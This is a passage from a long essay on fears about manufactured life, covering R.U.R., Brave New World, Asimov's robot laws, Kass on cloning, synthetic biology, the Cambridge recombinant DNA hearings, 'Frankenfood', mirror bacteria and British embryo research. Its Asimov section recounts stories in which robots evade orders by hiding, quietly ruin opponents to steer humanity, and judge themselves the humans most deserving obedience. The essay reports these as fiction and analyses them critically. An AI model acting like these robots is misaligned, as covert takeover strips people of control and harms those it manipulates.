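The London production of *R.U.R.* opened in the spring of 1923. The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) called the play's subtitle, "A Fantastic Melodrama", accurate and said the play disappointed anyone who mistook it for a play of ideas. Others did find ideas in it, and on 21 June the writers G. K. Chesterton and Bernard Shaw and the politician Commander Kenworthy debated its meaning before a full house at the same theatre. The Spectator reported that Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism.

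Seton Hill University's *RUR* quotes Čapek's reply to critics in the London *Saturday Review*, where he complained that they had paid too much attention to one device, when he himself "was much more interested in men than in Robots". He said he had written a comedy of science. Old Rossum stands for the materialism of the nineteenth century, which wanted to do away with God, and young Rossum for the modern scientist, who has no interest in such questions and wants to manufacture. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* opens with a line that describes the result: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands."

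Taken alone, that sentence is the usual warning about runaway science, but Čapek went on to say that nearly everyone in the play is right, in a passage that Warner (2020) quotes at length. Domin is right that technology frees people from heavy labour, and Alquist is right that it demoralises them. Busman, who keeps the company's accounts, is right that only industry can meet modern needs. Helena is right to be afraid, and the robots seem to be right to revolt. On this account, the disaster has no villain and does not result from a single avoidable act, such as Victor's flight from his laboratory.

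By 1935 the public had come to think of Karel Čapek's robots as metal. After reading a report of a Soviet film in which mechanical robots trample the world, Čapek wrote a newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He refused all responsibility for the notion that machines could take the place of people, or that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and called it "a severe insult to life". He wrote that his robots came from chemistry. He had imagined a new organic substance from which life might have developed if it had taken another path, because he respected life too much even to pretend that someone could make a living cell in a test tube. He conceded defeat, writing that the modern world "believes in machines more than it believes in life" and had therefore replaced his robots with steel ones.

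In 1923 Čapek stressed industry and the clash of good intentions, but in 1935 he stressed the mystery of life and claimed for himself "the metaphysical humility of a spiritualist". Looking back after fifteen years, he may well have tidied up his motives. In both statements, he described the robots as made of something like living matter. The plot depends on this, because if Sulla were made of tin, Domin's offer to open her up would be only a mechanic's demonstration. Blackbird notes that early English versions also changed the play's emphasis by cutting a long speech that Alquist makes at the end.

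### People made to specification

The factory in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) makes human beings, whereas Čapek's makes servants for them. The story opens in a London hatchery, where technicians fertilise eggs in glass and then make the lower grades of embryo bud, so that one egg can yield up to ninety-six identical people. The director calls this the principle of mass production applied to biology. The staff raise the embryos in bottles and give those destined for menial work too little oxygen, to stunt their brains. After they have "decanted" the babies, they condition each caste to enjoy its work. British politicians later invoked the novel in debates about embryos.

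Huxley's workers do not revolt, because the state has designed both their bodies and their contentment. Huxley sees the danger in how little each person then matters. The director says unorthodox behaviour is worse than murder because murder kills only an individual, then gestures at the incubators and adds: "We can make a new one with the greatest ease." Crematoria recover phosphorus from the dead for fertiliser. MIT Technology Review's *The Trouble with Knowledge* describes the same anxiety in discussions of genetic engineering, where people fear that "Jill can be designed by Jack for uses of his own" and that life will lose its value as a result.

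In Brave New World, this contempt for people may well have come before their manufacture. The World State wanted stability above everything and built the hatcheries to get it. A government that already regards people as parts of a machine would naturally choose to manufacture them, so Huxley did not show that making people causes contempt for them.

### Asimov's safeguards

The American biochemist and science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of robots that destroyed their makers. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he blamed the fates of Frankenstein and Rossum for a plot that other writers had repeated until it was stale. He agreed that knowledge has its dangers, but argued that people respond to dangerous things by making them safer, as when they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. His own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created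 by blasphemers". He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", a phrase he had already given to a robot company's mathematician in the story "Little Lost Robot" (1947).

In Asimov's stories, engineers build three laws into every robot's brain as a safeguard. He first stated them in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. This is a good answer to the overreach reading, since the remedy for a robot that is dangerous because of bad design is to design it better.

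But Asimov concedes a good deal to the fear in his plots, since a story in which the safeguards simply worked would have no plot. In "Little Lost Robot", robots at a space station keep dragging researchers out of mildly dangerous radiation, so the company quietly supplies some robots without the clause that forbids them to let people come to harm. An irritated physicist tells one of these to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two others that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is alarmed because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. She also says that robots are in many ways superior to people and would resent their orders, and that only the first law keeps them slavish. She suggests destroying all sixty-three, but her colleague objects to the cost.

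Two later Asimov stories go further. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy decide that they must protect humanity as a whole, so they quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them. Humanity loses control of its future without noticing, and Calvin approves. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company asks two advanced robots to decide which humans most deserve obedience, and the robots conclude that they themselves are the best qualified humans. Linda Hall Library is right that rebellion is central to the 2004 film *I, Robot* but not to Asimov's book. His robots more often take over by following their instructions, which a reader with the Frankenstein complex might find no more reassuring.

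The engineering in Asimov's stories also does little to make people value manufactured life. An engineer in "Runaround" recalls that the makers of early robots, hoping to calm the public, built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them. Such a safeguard protects the owner but not the robot, even if the robot has become a being that people can wrong, as Calvin's talk of resentment suggests some have.

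### From making to owning

The fear that manufactured life will be treated as having little value rests on the argument that people own what they make, and can therefore price it, replace it and throw it away. Once people are used to treating made beings this way, the argument goes, they will come to see all living beings, including themselves, the same way.

American law gives some support to the idea that people can own the living things they make. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that could break down oil, because a human being had made it. But Congress barred patents on human organisms in 2011, and no parent owns a child, however the child was conceived. People have also been owned without being manufactured. The enslaved people whose freedom Canning wanted to postpone had been born in the ordinary way, and Parliament still compensated their owners. Who counts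 as property depends on law and power, and having made something is only one excuse for claiming it.

After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, Leon Kass developed a version of the argument that does not depend on legal ownership. Kass is an American physician and philosopher who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005. In a 1998 speech, presented in Americans United for Life's *Dr. Leon Kass on the Hubris of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2021), he said that people had to decide whether children "are going to be made rather than begotten". Kass (1998) argues in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that a couple who beget a child give life to someone who comes from what they are. They do not choose the child's genes, and they tacitly agree to accept whoever arrives. People who clone a child choose the whole genetic blueprint for reasons of their own. With any product, Kass says,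 "the artificer stands above it, not as an equal but as a superior". He considers this relation despotic even when there is only one clone and its parents are kind.

Kass expects money to make things worse. He imagines an infertile couple who ask a doctor to clone one of them. The doctor, who is part-owner of the cloning company, explains the drawbacks, then brings out a catalogue of healthy and talented donors and suggests they have a better baby. Kass also predicts a trade in eggs and embryos "priced according to the merit of the donor". He was partly right about the eggs. In 1999 a couple advertised in student newspapers at leading American universities, offering $50,000 for the eggs of a tall, athletic woman with high test scores. The offer put a price on eggs rather than on a child, but the couple were still trying to buy particular traits.

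The New Atlantis applies the same thought to Shelley, arguing that Victor wronged the creature by making it "not to be loved by parents but evaluated by manufacturers". This joins the two readings of the novel. Victor deserts the creature because he judges it as a product and finds it defective. Kass's appeal to disgust fits the novel much less well, because revulsion misleads almost everyone who meets the creature. Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument", but he holds that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words, and he counts "Frankensteinian hubris" among the things that rightly repel them.

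In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a partial test of whether conception in a laboratory leads parents to see a child as a product. Kass says that the move from begetting to making had "already begun with IVF", and College of Charleston's *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of teaching notes, raises the question of whether an opponent of cloning must also oppose other kinds of assisted reproduction. According to the notes, more than 50,000 American babies a year are conceived with such help, so any such effect on parents should have been noticed by now. In 1995 the British psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues compared families who had used IVF or donated sperm with families who had conceived naturally. The parents who had used assisted conception did better on measures of parenting, probably because they had wanted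 a child badly enough to go through a great deal of treatment. The children in both groups were doing equally well.

Defenders of Kass can fairly reply that his main objection is to choosing a child's genes, and that it hardly applies to ordinary IVF, which leaves them to chance. The IVF evidence does rule out the cruder claim that a child loses value by being conceived in a dish, but we can learn little from it about children whose parents have chosen their traits.

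### Life as a parts list

Even a cloned child would grow from living cells. Kass made the same point about laboratory conception, which he said involves "no new formation from the dust of the ground" (quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *On babies and words*). Synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, hope eventually to make organisms from non-living chemicals. In 1999 the bioethicist Mildred Cho and three colleagues warned in *Science* that such work could encourage people to define life as nothing more than DNA, and so threaten "the special status of living things". Joachim Boldt and Oliver Müller added in 2008 that talk of genetic "Lego bricks" and "living machines" equates organisms with artefacts. They feared that this might weaken society's respect for higher forms of life in the very long run.

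In 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made the question topical by assembling a bacterial genome from chemicals and putting it into a cell of another species, after removing that cell's own DNA. Newspapers accused them of playing God. The scientists had not made the rest of the cell, so it was debatable whether this was artificial life. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) set that debate aside and ask whether creating artificial life would be morally different from producing a similar organism by breeding or modifying an existing one.

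They answer Cho's worry in stages. Nearly all biologists already accept that physical facts determine the facts about living things, and a synthetic bacterium would show nothing more than that. It would not show that life is "only" chemistry, let alone only genes. Even if people drew that conclusion, they would have no reason to value one another less, because hardly anyone thinks that being alive is what gives a being a claim on others. People kill bacteria on their skin and weeds in their gardens without remorse. They think a person or an animal matters because it can feel, suffer or reason, and it would keep those capacities even if life were only chemistry.

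The same reasoning makes a being's origin irrelevant. Douglas and colleagues say that if biologists built a human embryo from scratch and it grew into a person, that person would have the same rights as anyone else. They also imagine a scientist who builds a chimpanzee solely for medical experiments, and say that being docile and useful in the laboratory would not by itself make it a good chimpanzee. This is a convincing answer to Domin, who concludes that because his factory made Sulla, she cannot be killed.

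It is a less complete answer to the fear itself, which is mostly about how people will behave. Owners can be wrong about what they owe their property and mistreat it for centuries. Douglas and colleagues say it would be uncharitable to assume, without evidence, that people will draw mistaken conclusions about life, but a lack of evidence is no reason for confidence either. They also give the troubling example of cows, pigs and chickens, which people bred for food and perhaps treat so harshly partly because they think an animal's purpose is the one its breeders gave it. They rightly observe that this problem is not special to artificial life, since farm animals descend from other animals. But these animals, like Čapek's robots, were designed for a use. That seems a likelier source of contempt than the chemistry of their origin, and it would expose a robot built to serve to far more contempt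 than a child whose parents simply wanted one.

The argument is weakest in its last step, from made beings to all beings. In *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life*, Persson (2021) compares life to the Mona Lisa, which has lost no value despite the countless postcards sold of it. He concludes that the ability to make life would probably not change the value of existing life, though people might value synthetic life less, which he finds disturbing. He takes seriously the worry that people will come to see every organism as a product, and cannot rule it out. But he points out that people already treat most animals this way, while societies have gradually extended moral concern to more groups. Breeders have made animals to order for thousands of years, yet many of the countries that did so on the largest scale abolished slavery in the last two centuries.

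Most people's unease about creating life may be mainly about human life. Van den Belt (2009), in *Playing God in Frankenstein's Footsteps*, studied the early debate about synthetic biology and found that secular organisations used the charge of playing God most, while liberal theologians generally denied that it was a religious argument. He suggests that the offended party is "a deified Nature" and not the God of the Bible. He found some vague uneasiness that life might lose its special meaning, but most of the concerns were about human beings. He therefore expected people to accept synthetic biology as long as it produced only new microbes and did not directly affect human life.

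## Genetic engineering: the Cambridge hearings, "Frankenfood" and mirror life

In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, mentioned Frankenstein when he tried to stop Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from making new microbes. Van den Belt expected people to accept new microbes only if they did not directly affect human life, and the mayor's opposition roughly fits this, since he thought these microbes might get into the drains. Similar fears arose over genetically modified food in the 1990s and over "mirror" bacteria from 2024, though the people who voiced them relied on Frankenstein's monster to very different degrees.

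### Asilomar

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the pieces with bacterial enzymes. In 1972, researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces it has cut will join. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, when specialists heard about this at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Before leaving, the attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

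The worry had begun two years earlier with one experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes from one organism to another. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg in June 1971 to say that this was a bad combination, and later called the state of the field "a pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg asked colleagues what they thought and put off the *E. coli* part of the work. The danger was uncertain even then. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and researchers found no sign of extra cancers in what they knew of the several million people who received it.

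In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast and agreed that work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical precautions ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological ones included using weakened bacteria that should die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines.

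Berg had chosen the participants, and nearly all of them did this kind of work. A left-wing group called Science for the People complained in an open letter that nobody should settle such a matter "without public participation". Much of the public, meanwhile, associated gene splicing with more ambitious projects than altering gut bacteria. In a 1975 report quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, *The New York Times* wrote that a "once science-fictional idea" was coming closer and might allow people to breed "armies of obedient slaves".

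### The mayor and the drains

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second strictest kind, in the middle of Cambridge. It announced a public meeting about the plan in a local paper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and on 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* ran their worries on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, noticed it. Vellucci had spent years picking fights with the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a car park. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) also traces his motives to the factory district of East Cambridge that elected him. People there were used to others deciding where to put hazardous work, and Vellucci suspected that his father had died of a disease he caught at work.

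Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned in the press release that scientists might make a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", and that a microorganism could do as much damage as a full-scale monster. At the hearing he told the scientists that anything might come out of the laboratory: contamination, infections, or "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Cambridge Day (2026) gives the remark in full, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* brought a shorter version to a national readership in 1977.

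The press liked the monster, but Vellucci's questions were mostly practical. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Kirsner's *From Controversy to Cure* quotes him asking whether scientists ever have accidents. Vellucci also wanted to know why anyone would do the work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country rather than in a remote P4 laboratory. When a biochemist assured him that the research was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, into which the city's sewers overflowed. These were sensible concerns to raise about a microbe, and the scientists at Asilomar, who had thought hard about containing microbes in the laboratory, had thought much less about the surrounding city.

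On 7 July the council voted by five to four for a three-month moratorium. It covered only the riskier P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year. Vellucci had hoped for two years. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and the universities complied. Robert Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that many residents took the scientists' willingness to pause as a sign of guilt. This was awkward for the scientists behind Asilomar, who had paused to show that people could trust them. It also came at a bad time, soon after Watergate and the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated.

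The council handed the question to a review board of residents, including a clerk, a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People. Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. None of them had done biological research. They ran their meetings like a court, heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and agreed unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

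Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA, remembers that some opponents thought moving genes between species violated God's law. The board called such "philosophical issues" beyond its charge. It therefore declined to rule on the overreach reading of *Frankenstein*, and its proposals dealt with what makers must do after they have made something. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in the guts of their staff, and to report any unusual illness. It also set up a permanent committee to inspect the laboratories, banned the most hazardous experiments, and fined offenders $200 a day.

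Vellucci first asked the council for a total ban. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance, which passed by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, he then filed an affidavit stating that he strongly opposed it.

### Biogen comes to town

Many scientists expected the ordinance to drive research away, and at first it drove some away. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Gilbert did some of his gene cloning at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared delays at home. In 1980 Biogen, a company that Gilbert and others had founded in Geneva, looked for an American site and chose Cambridge. The city learned from Biogen's letter that the council had repealed the ordinance by mistake two years before, and the company helped to revive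 it.

Scheffler found Biogen's reasons for choosing Cambridge in the company's internal papers. Its scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and an executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle has been fought", whereas the other towns nearby were unpredictable. When the Genetics Institute, another young company, tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, some 200 residents turned out to question it, and the aldermen refused it a permit. One alderman asked the scientists how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if the work had frightened experts five years earlier. The company then tried Boston, where residents also organised against it, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

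Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise credit the ordinance, which they call the most restrictive in the United States, with anchoring the industry. The ordinance may deserve less credit than that, because the universities were the main attraction and would have been there anyway. Companies around San Francisco also flourished in towns they had picked for their lax rules. Still, the Cambridge case shows that public alarm followed by regulation need not kill a new technology. About 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in the city today.

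In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. This was roughly what Vellucci had feared, and the company's president had to sample the sewers. The bacteria were of a harmless kind, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant research there or anywhere else. Vellucci had come round by then. In 1981 he had cast the only vote against letting private companies in under the revised ordinance, but the next year, according to the head of the Genetics Institute, he privately promised to "roast" the company at its hearing while saying he wanted it in the city. At the opening of Biogen's new plant he said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes".

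George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in Gilbert's laboratory in those years, thinks people were both too afraid and not afraid enough. He told the Crimson that everyone worried about accidental release and ignored the possibility that somebody might do harm on purpose.

### "Frankenfood"

Journalists and critics often invoked Frankenstein when biologists altered genes, but rarely when they only read them. *In the shadow of Frankenstein* (Nerlich, 2018) finds few references to him in the reception of the structure of DNA in 1953 or of the Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, but many in the reception of gene splicing, cloned sheep and stem cells. The most successful word coined from his name, "Frankenfood", came out of an argument about genetically engineered tomatoes.

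In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would judge food from genetically engineered plants by what was in it, not by how the plant was bred. Companies would need special approval only if the new food differed significantly from the old, and most such food would need no special label. Krimsky, the sociologist from the Cambridge review board, attacked the policy in *The New York Times*. Paul Lewis, who taught English at Boston College, wrote to the paper in support of him. If scientists wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", Lewis suggested, perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". He attributed the story to Mary Shelley, but the torches come from Whale's 1931 film.

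Lewis's complaint was narrower than the word "Frankenfood" suggests. As CASTAC's *Behind the Monster*, a post on an anthropologists' blog, explains, he objected that the FDA had exempted these crops from case-by-case review. Even a keen supporter of modified crops could agree that makers and regulators have a duty to check each one. But the word on its own implies that the food is monstrous, and plant geneticists and the industry responded to that charge. They called the label inaccurate and alarmist, and cited evidence that modified food is safe to eat. They had a good case. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2016 that there was no substantiated evidence that food from the modified crops on sale was riskier than other food. This record is also some reason to think that light review was enough, though it cannot show that the next crop will need no more.

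Other people made the same complaint without mentioning Frankenstein. In June 1992 a reader wrote to the Los Angeles Times (*Genetically Engineered Food*, 1992) that the industry would be policing itself, like a fox guarding the henhouse. The reader noted that the FDA had just taken silicone breast implants off the market, "after the damage was done".

For several years the word had little visible effect. It "rapidly spread into popular use at the end of the 1990s", according to Iina Hellsten, who studied its use on the web and is quoted by Nerlich. In February 1999 London's *Daily Mirror* depicted the prime minister, Tony Blair, as the monster because he had said he was happy to eat modified food. American magazines followed that summer. A law review article, *Genetically Modified Foods* (2000), lists "The Curse of Frankenfood" in *U.S. News & World Report* and "Frankenstein Foods?" in *Newsweek*.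 Also in 1999, campaigners forced Monsanto to give up plans for "terminator" seeds, which would have grown into plants with sterile seed, and in December protesters denounced modified food in the streets of Seattle.

### Why Europeans refused it

By then the European Union had stopped approving new modified crops, a halt that lasted from late 1998 to 2004. Supermarkets took modified ingredients out of their own products. The order of events is evidence against crediting the word "Frankenfood" for this, although it was short and funny and suited headlines. From 1996, four years after Lewis coined it, two British supermarket chains sold purée made from modified tomatoes, in cans labelled as such. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and for a while outsold it. The comparison with the United States is stronger evidence. Americans read the same headlines in 1999 and went on eating much as before.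 LA Weekly reported at about that time that modified varieties made up 55 percent of the American soybean crop, and estimated that more than 60 percent of supermarket products contained modified ingredients.

Many people blame BSE, or mad cow disease, instead. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The first American shipments of genetically modified soya arrived that autumn. The timing fits Britain very well but Austria badly, since more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before their country found its first case of BSE. Claire Marris and her colleagues, who ran focus groups in five European countries around 2000, found that people did talk about BSE, but as a typical example of how officials behave when they do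 not know something.

That points to a more general distrust of regulators, for which there is better evidence. George Gaskell and his colleagues compared European and American surveys in *Science* in 1999 and found that Americans had far more confidence in their food regulators. Distrust would also explain why reassurance worked so poorly in Europe, since it came from people the public no longer believed. But the surveys were taken during the dispute over modified food, so they cannot show whether the distrust came before the opposition. Some Europeans may have lost faith in their regulators because of modified food.

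Unlike the purée, the soya had no label. Monsanto had altered it to survive the company's own weedkiller, and exporters shipped it mixed with the ordinary crop, so shoppers could not avoid it even if they read every packet. People who already suspected that someone was hiding something took this as proof. Yet Americans had no labels either and did not revolt. Labelling also failed to win Europeans back. The EU began to require labels in the late 1990s and widened the rules in 2004, but most shops preferred not to stock products that needed them.

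Europeans also had very little to gain from modified food. Pelletier (2005), a nutrition scientist, notes that companies designed the first generation of modified crops to solve production problems. Farmers and seed companies benefited, while shoppers who bought the soya took on any risk without a noticeable benefit. The tomatoes were an exception. The purée was cheap, and in America the Flavr Savr tomato of 1994 came with a label and a brochure promising "Summertime Taste … Year-Round!" (Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*). Surveys in the 1990s found Europeans much warmer towards medical uses of gene technology than towards modified food. Diabetics all over Europe inject insulin from genetically engineered bacteria, and hardly anyone calls it Frankeninsulin. But American shoppers gained no more from the soya than Europeans did, so the lack of benefit cannot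 by itself explain why only Europeans refused it.

Most likely, Europeans saw no reason to take a risk on the word of officials they distrusted, and the unlabelled soya turned this reluctance into anger. "Frankenfood" then gave newspapers a name for a dispute already under way. The word may well have made the dispute louder and longer. It also made the dispute vaguer, because people who used it could be objecting to a gene, a company, a missing label or a missing safety review, each of which calls for a different remedy.

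European judges and lawmakers have since taken up the question Lewis raised in 1992. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules for genetically modified organisms cover plants altered by gene editing, which changes an organism's own DNA at a chosen spot and need not add foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to loosen the rules for what the EU calls new genomic techniques. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from the full risk assessment, and food made from them would need no label, though bags of seed would. Plants with larger changes, and those altered to tolerate weedkillers, would stay under the old rules. The agreement provides for a two-year transition, so in 2026 the law still treats gene-edited crops as genetically modified. Supporters of the change judge a plant by its characteristics,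 much as the FDA did. Opponents reply that this lets companies put new plants into food without a full check and without telling the people who eat them, which is roughly the objection Lewis made.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life, a kind of organism that does not exist. Some of them had spent years working towards it, as two of the signatories recall in Think Global Health. They published a 299-page technical report and a short article in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life" (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The 38 include George Church from the Cambridge quarrel, Craig Venter, whose institute had put a chemically assembled genome into a bacterium in 2010, and two Nobel laureates.

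Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known living things build their DNA from "right-handed" parts and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule the other way round. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so a mirror organism could exist only if people made one. In a suitable broth, it would live and divide just like the ordinary bacterium it was modeled on, but its contact with other forms of life would cause problems.

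Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule fits the body's detectors poorly, like a left hand in a right glove. Laboratory work on single mirror proteins supports this, since immune cells have trouble cutting them up for inspection and the proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. A healthy body clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly get through the skin and the gut wall. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would fail to clear mirror bacteria, as would many animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria either, and many of the microscopic creatures that eat bacteria might not eat them.

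The scientists argue that a mirror bacterium could survive even though most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, they say, and soil, water and living bodies contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. If all this is right, mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species without predators and keep infecting people, animals and crops from the environment.

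The article doesn't mention a monster. Journalists have supplied their own images. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* has one in its title, and Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, opens with the mirror universes of science fiction. But the fear that people will make a living thing and be unable to contain it is old, and Victor had it when he pictured a race of devils spreading over the earth. Victor skipped steps in reaching that conclusion, whereas the scientists give a reason for each step. Their warning is therefore a conditional forecast, and critics can dispute any of the reasons. An immunologist could show that some part of the immune system works well on mirror molecules, or an ecologist could show that the bacteria would find too little food to compete.

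The scientists acknowledge that the danger from mirror organisms is uncertain. They write that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely. The evidence is strongest for single molecules and weakest for whole ecosystems, where the catastrophe would happen. Nobody can run the decisive experiment without making a mirror organism. The scientists therefore hold that mirror organisms should not be made unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe.

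This is the precautionary principle again, and it invites Sunstein's objection that there are usually risks on both sides. Here the risk of forgoing mirror bacteria is unusually small. The field's useful products are single mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make good drugs, and chemists can make these without any mirror bacterium. The scientists want that research to continue. They also considered a safeguard similar to one Victor overlooked, which was to make the companion infertile. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance found only in the laboratory. The scientists answer that the bacterium might evolve a way round this, that people make mistakes, and that once it existed somebody else could remove the safeguard or build a version without it. According to Church, everyone ignored a danger close to this last one in 1976. The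 signatories think that no containment is good enough for mirror life, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had decided that they could proceed if containment was adequate.

Institutions have moved quickly for a danger that may be decades away. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester in September, and then at a US National Academies workshop, recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). According to Ecoticias, an environmental news site, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct as a first step towards regulation. The World Health Organization published questions and answers on the subject in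 February 2026. None of these measures has the force of the Cambridge ordinance, which could close a laboratory.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think making one would take another ten to thirty years. The debate is now about how far short of a living cell researchers should stop. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory builds mirror-image enzymes, discussed whether to halt mirror-image molecular biology in a commentary for *Nature* in September 2025. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites the commentary among the papers that preceded the Manchester meeting.

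The line is hard to draw because the danger comes from two respectable fields. Some chemists make mirror molecules in the hope of better drugs, and some biologists are trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch to understand how cells work. Both groups bring a mirror bacterium closer, even if they don't want one, because somebody else could combine their methods. In March 2026 the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board noted that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and warned that further progress would increase "the range of actors who might attempt" the rest.

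## Embryo research in Britain, 1978 to 2008

In July 1978, in Oldham, near Manchester, Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by IVF. Robert Edwards, an embryologist, had fertilised Brown's egg in a dish, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist, had placed the embryo in her womb. Real scientists had never come closer to what Victor Frankenstein does, although Edwards and Steptoe started from living cells, not dead tissue, and Louise had two parents to care for her, whereas Frankenstein abandons his creature.

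Dow (2017), in *‘The men who made the breakthrough’*, found that British newspapers celebrated the birth as a triumph for British science and a source of hope for infertile couples. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* points out that they focused on one couple's happiness rather than on the technique and its other possible uses. Nerlich quotes *The Sun* assuring its readers, two weeks before the birth, that Steptoe did not think himself "a medical wizard or a modern Frankenstein tampering with nature". The newspaper made the comparison only to dismiss it, as defenders of the research would often do later.

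### The question for Parliament

Many of the MPs who later wanted to ban embryo research accepted IVF for married couples. But doctors usually fertilised more eggs than they could return to the womb, and scientists wanted to study the remaining embryos, which would then perish. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the whole field. Its report of July 1984 made 63 recommendations. A majority of the members would allow licensed research for the first 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. Before then nobody can tell which cells will form the foetus and which the placenta, and the embryo may still split into twins. Seven of the sixteen members signed dissents on research, according to Hansard (1984), and some of them opposed all embryo research.

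No British law covered embryo research. The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, later told MPs that scientists could lawfully try to clone a person or cross one with an animal, and that only their own sense of responsibility and a voluntary code held them back. Parliament had to decide whether to permit research under strict legal controls or prohibit it.

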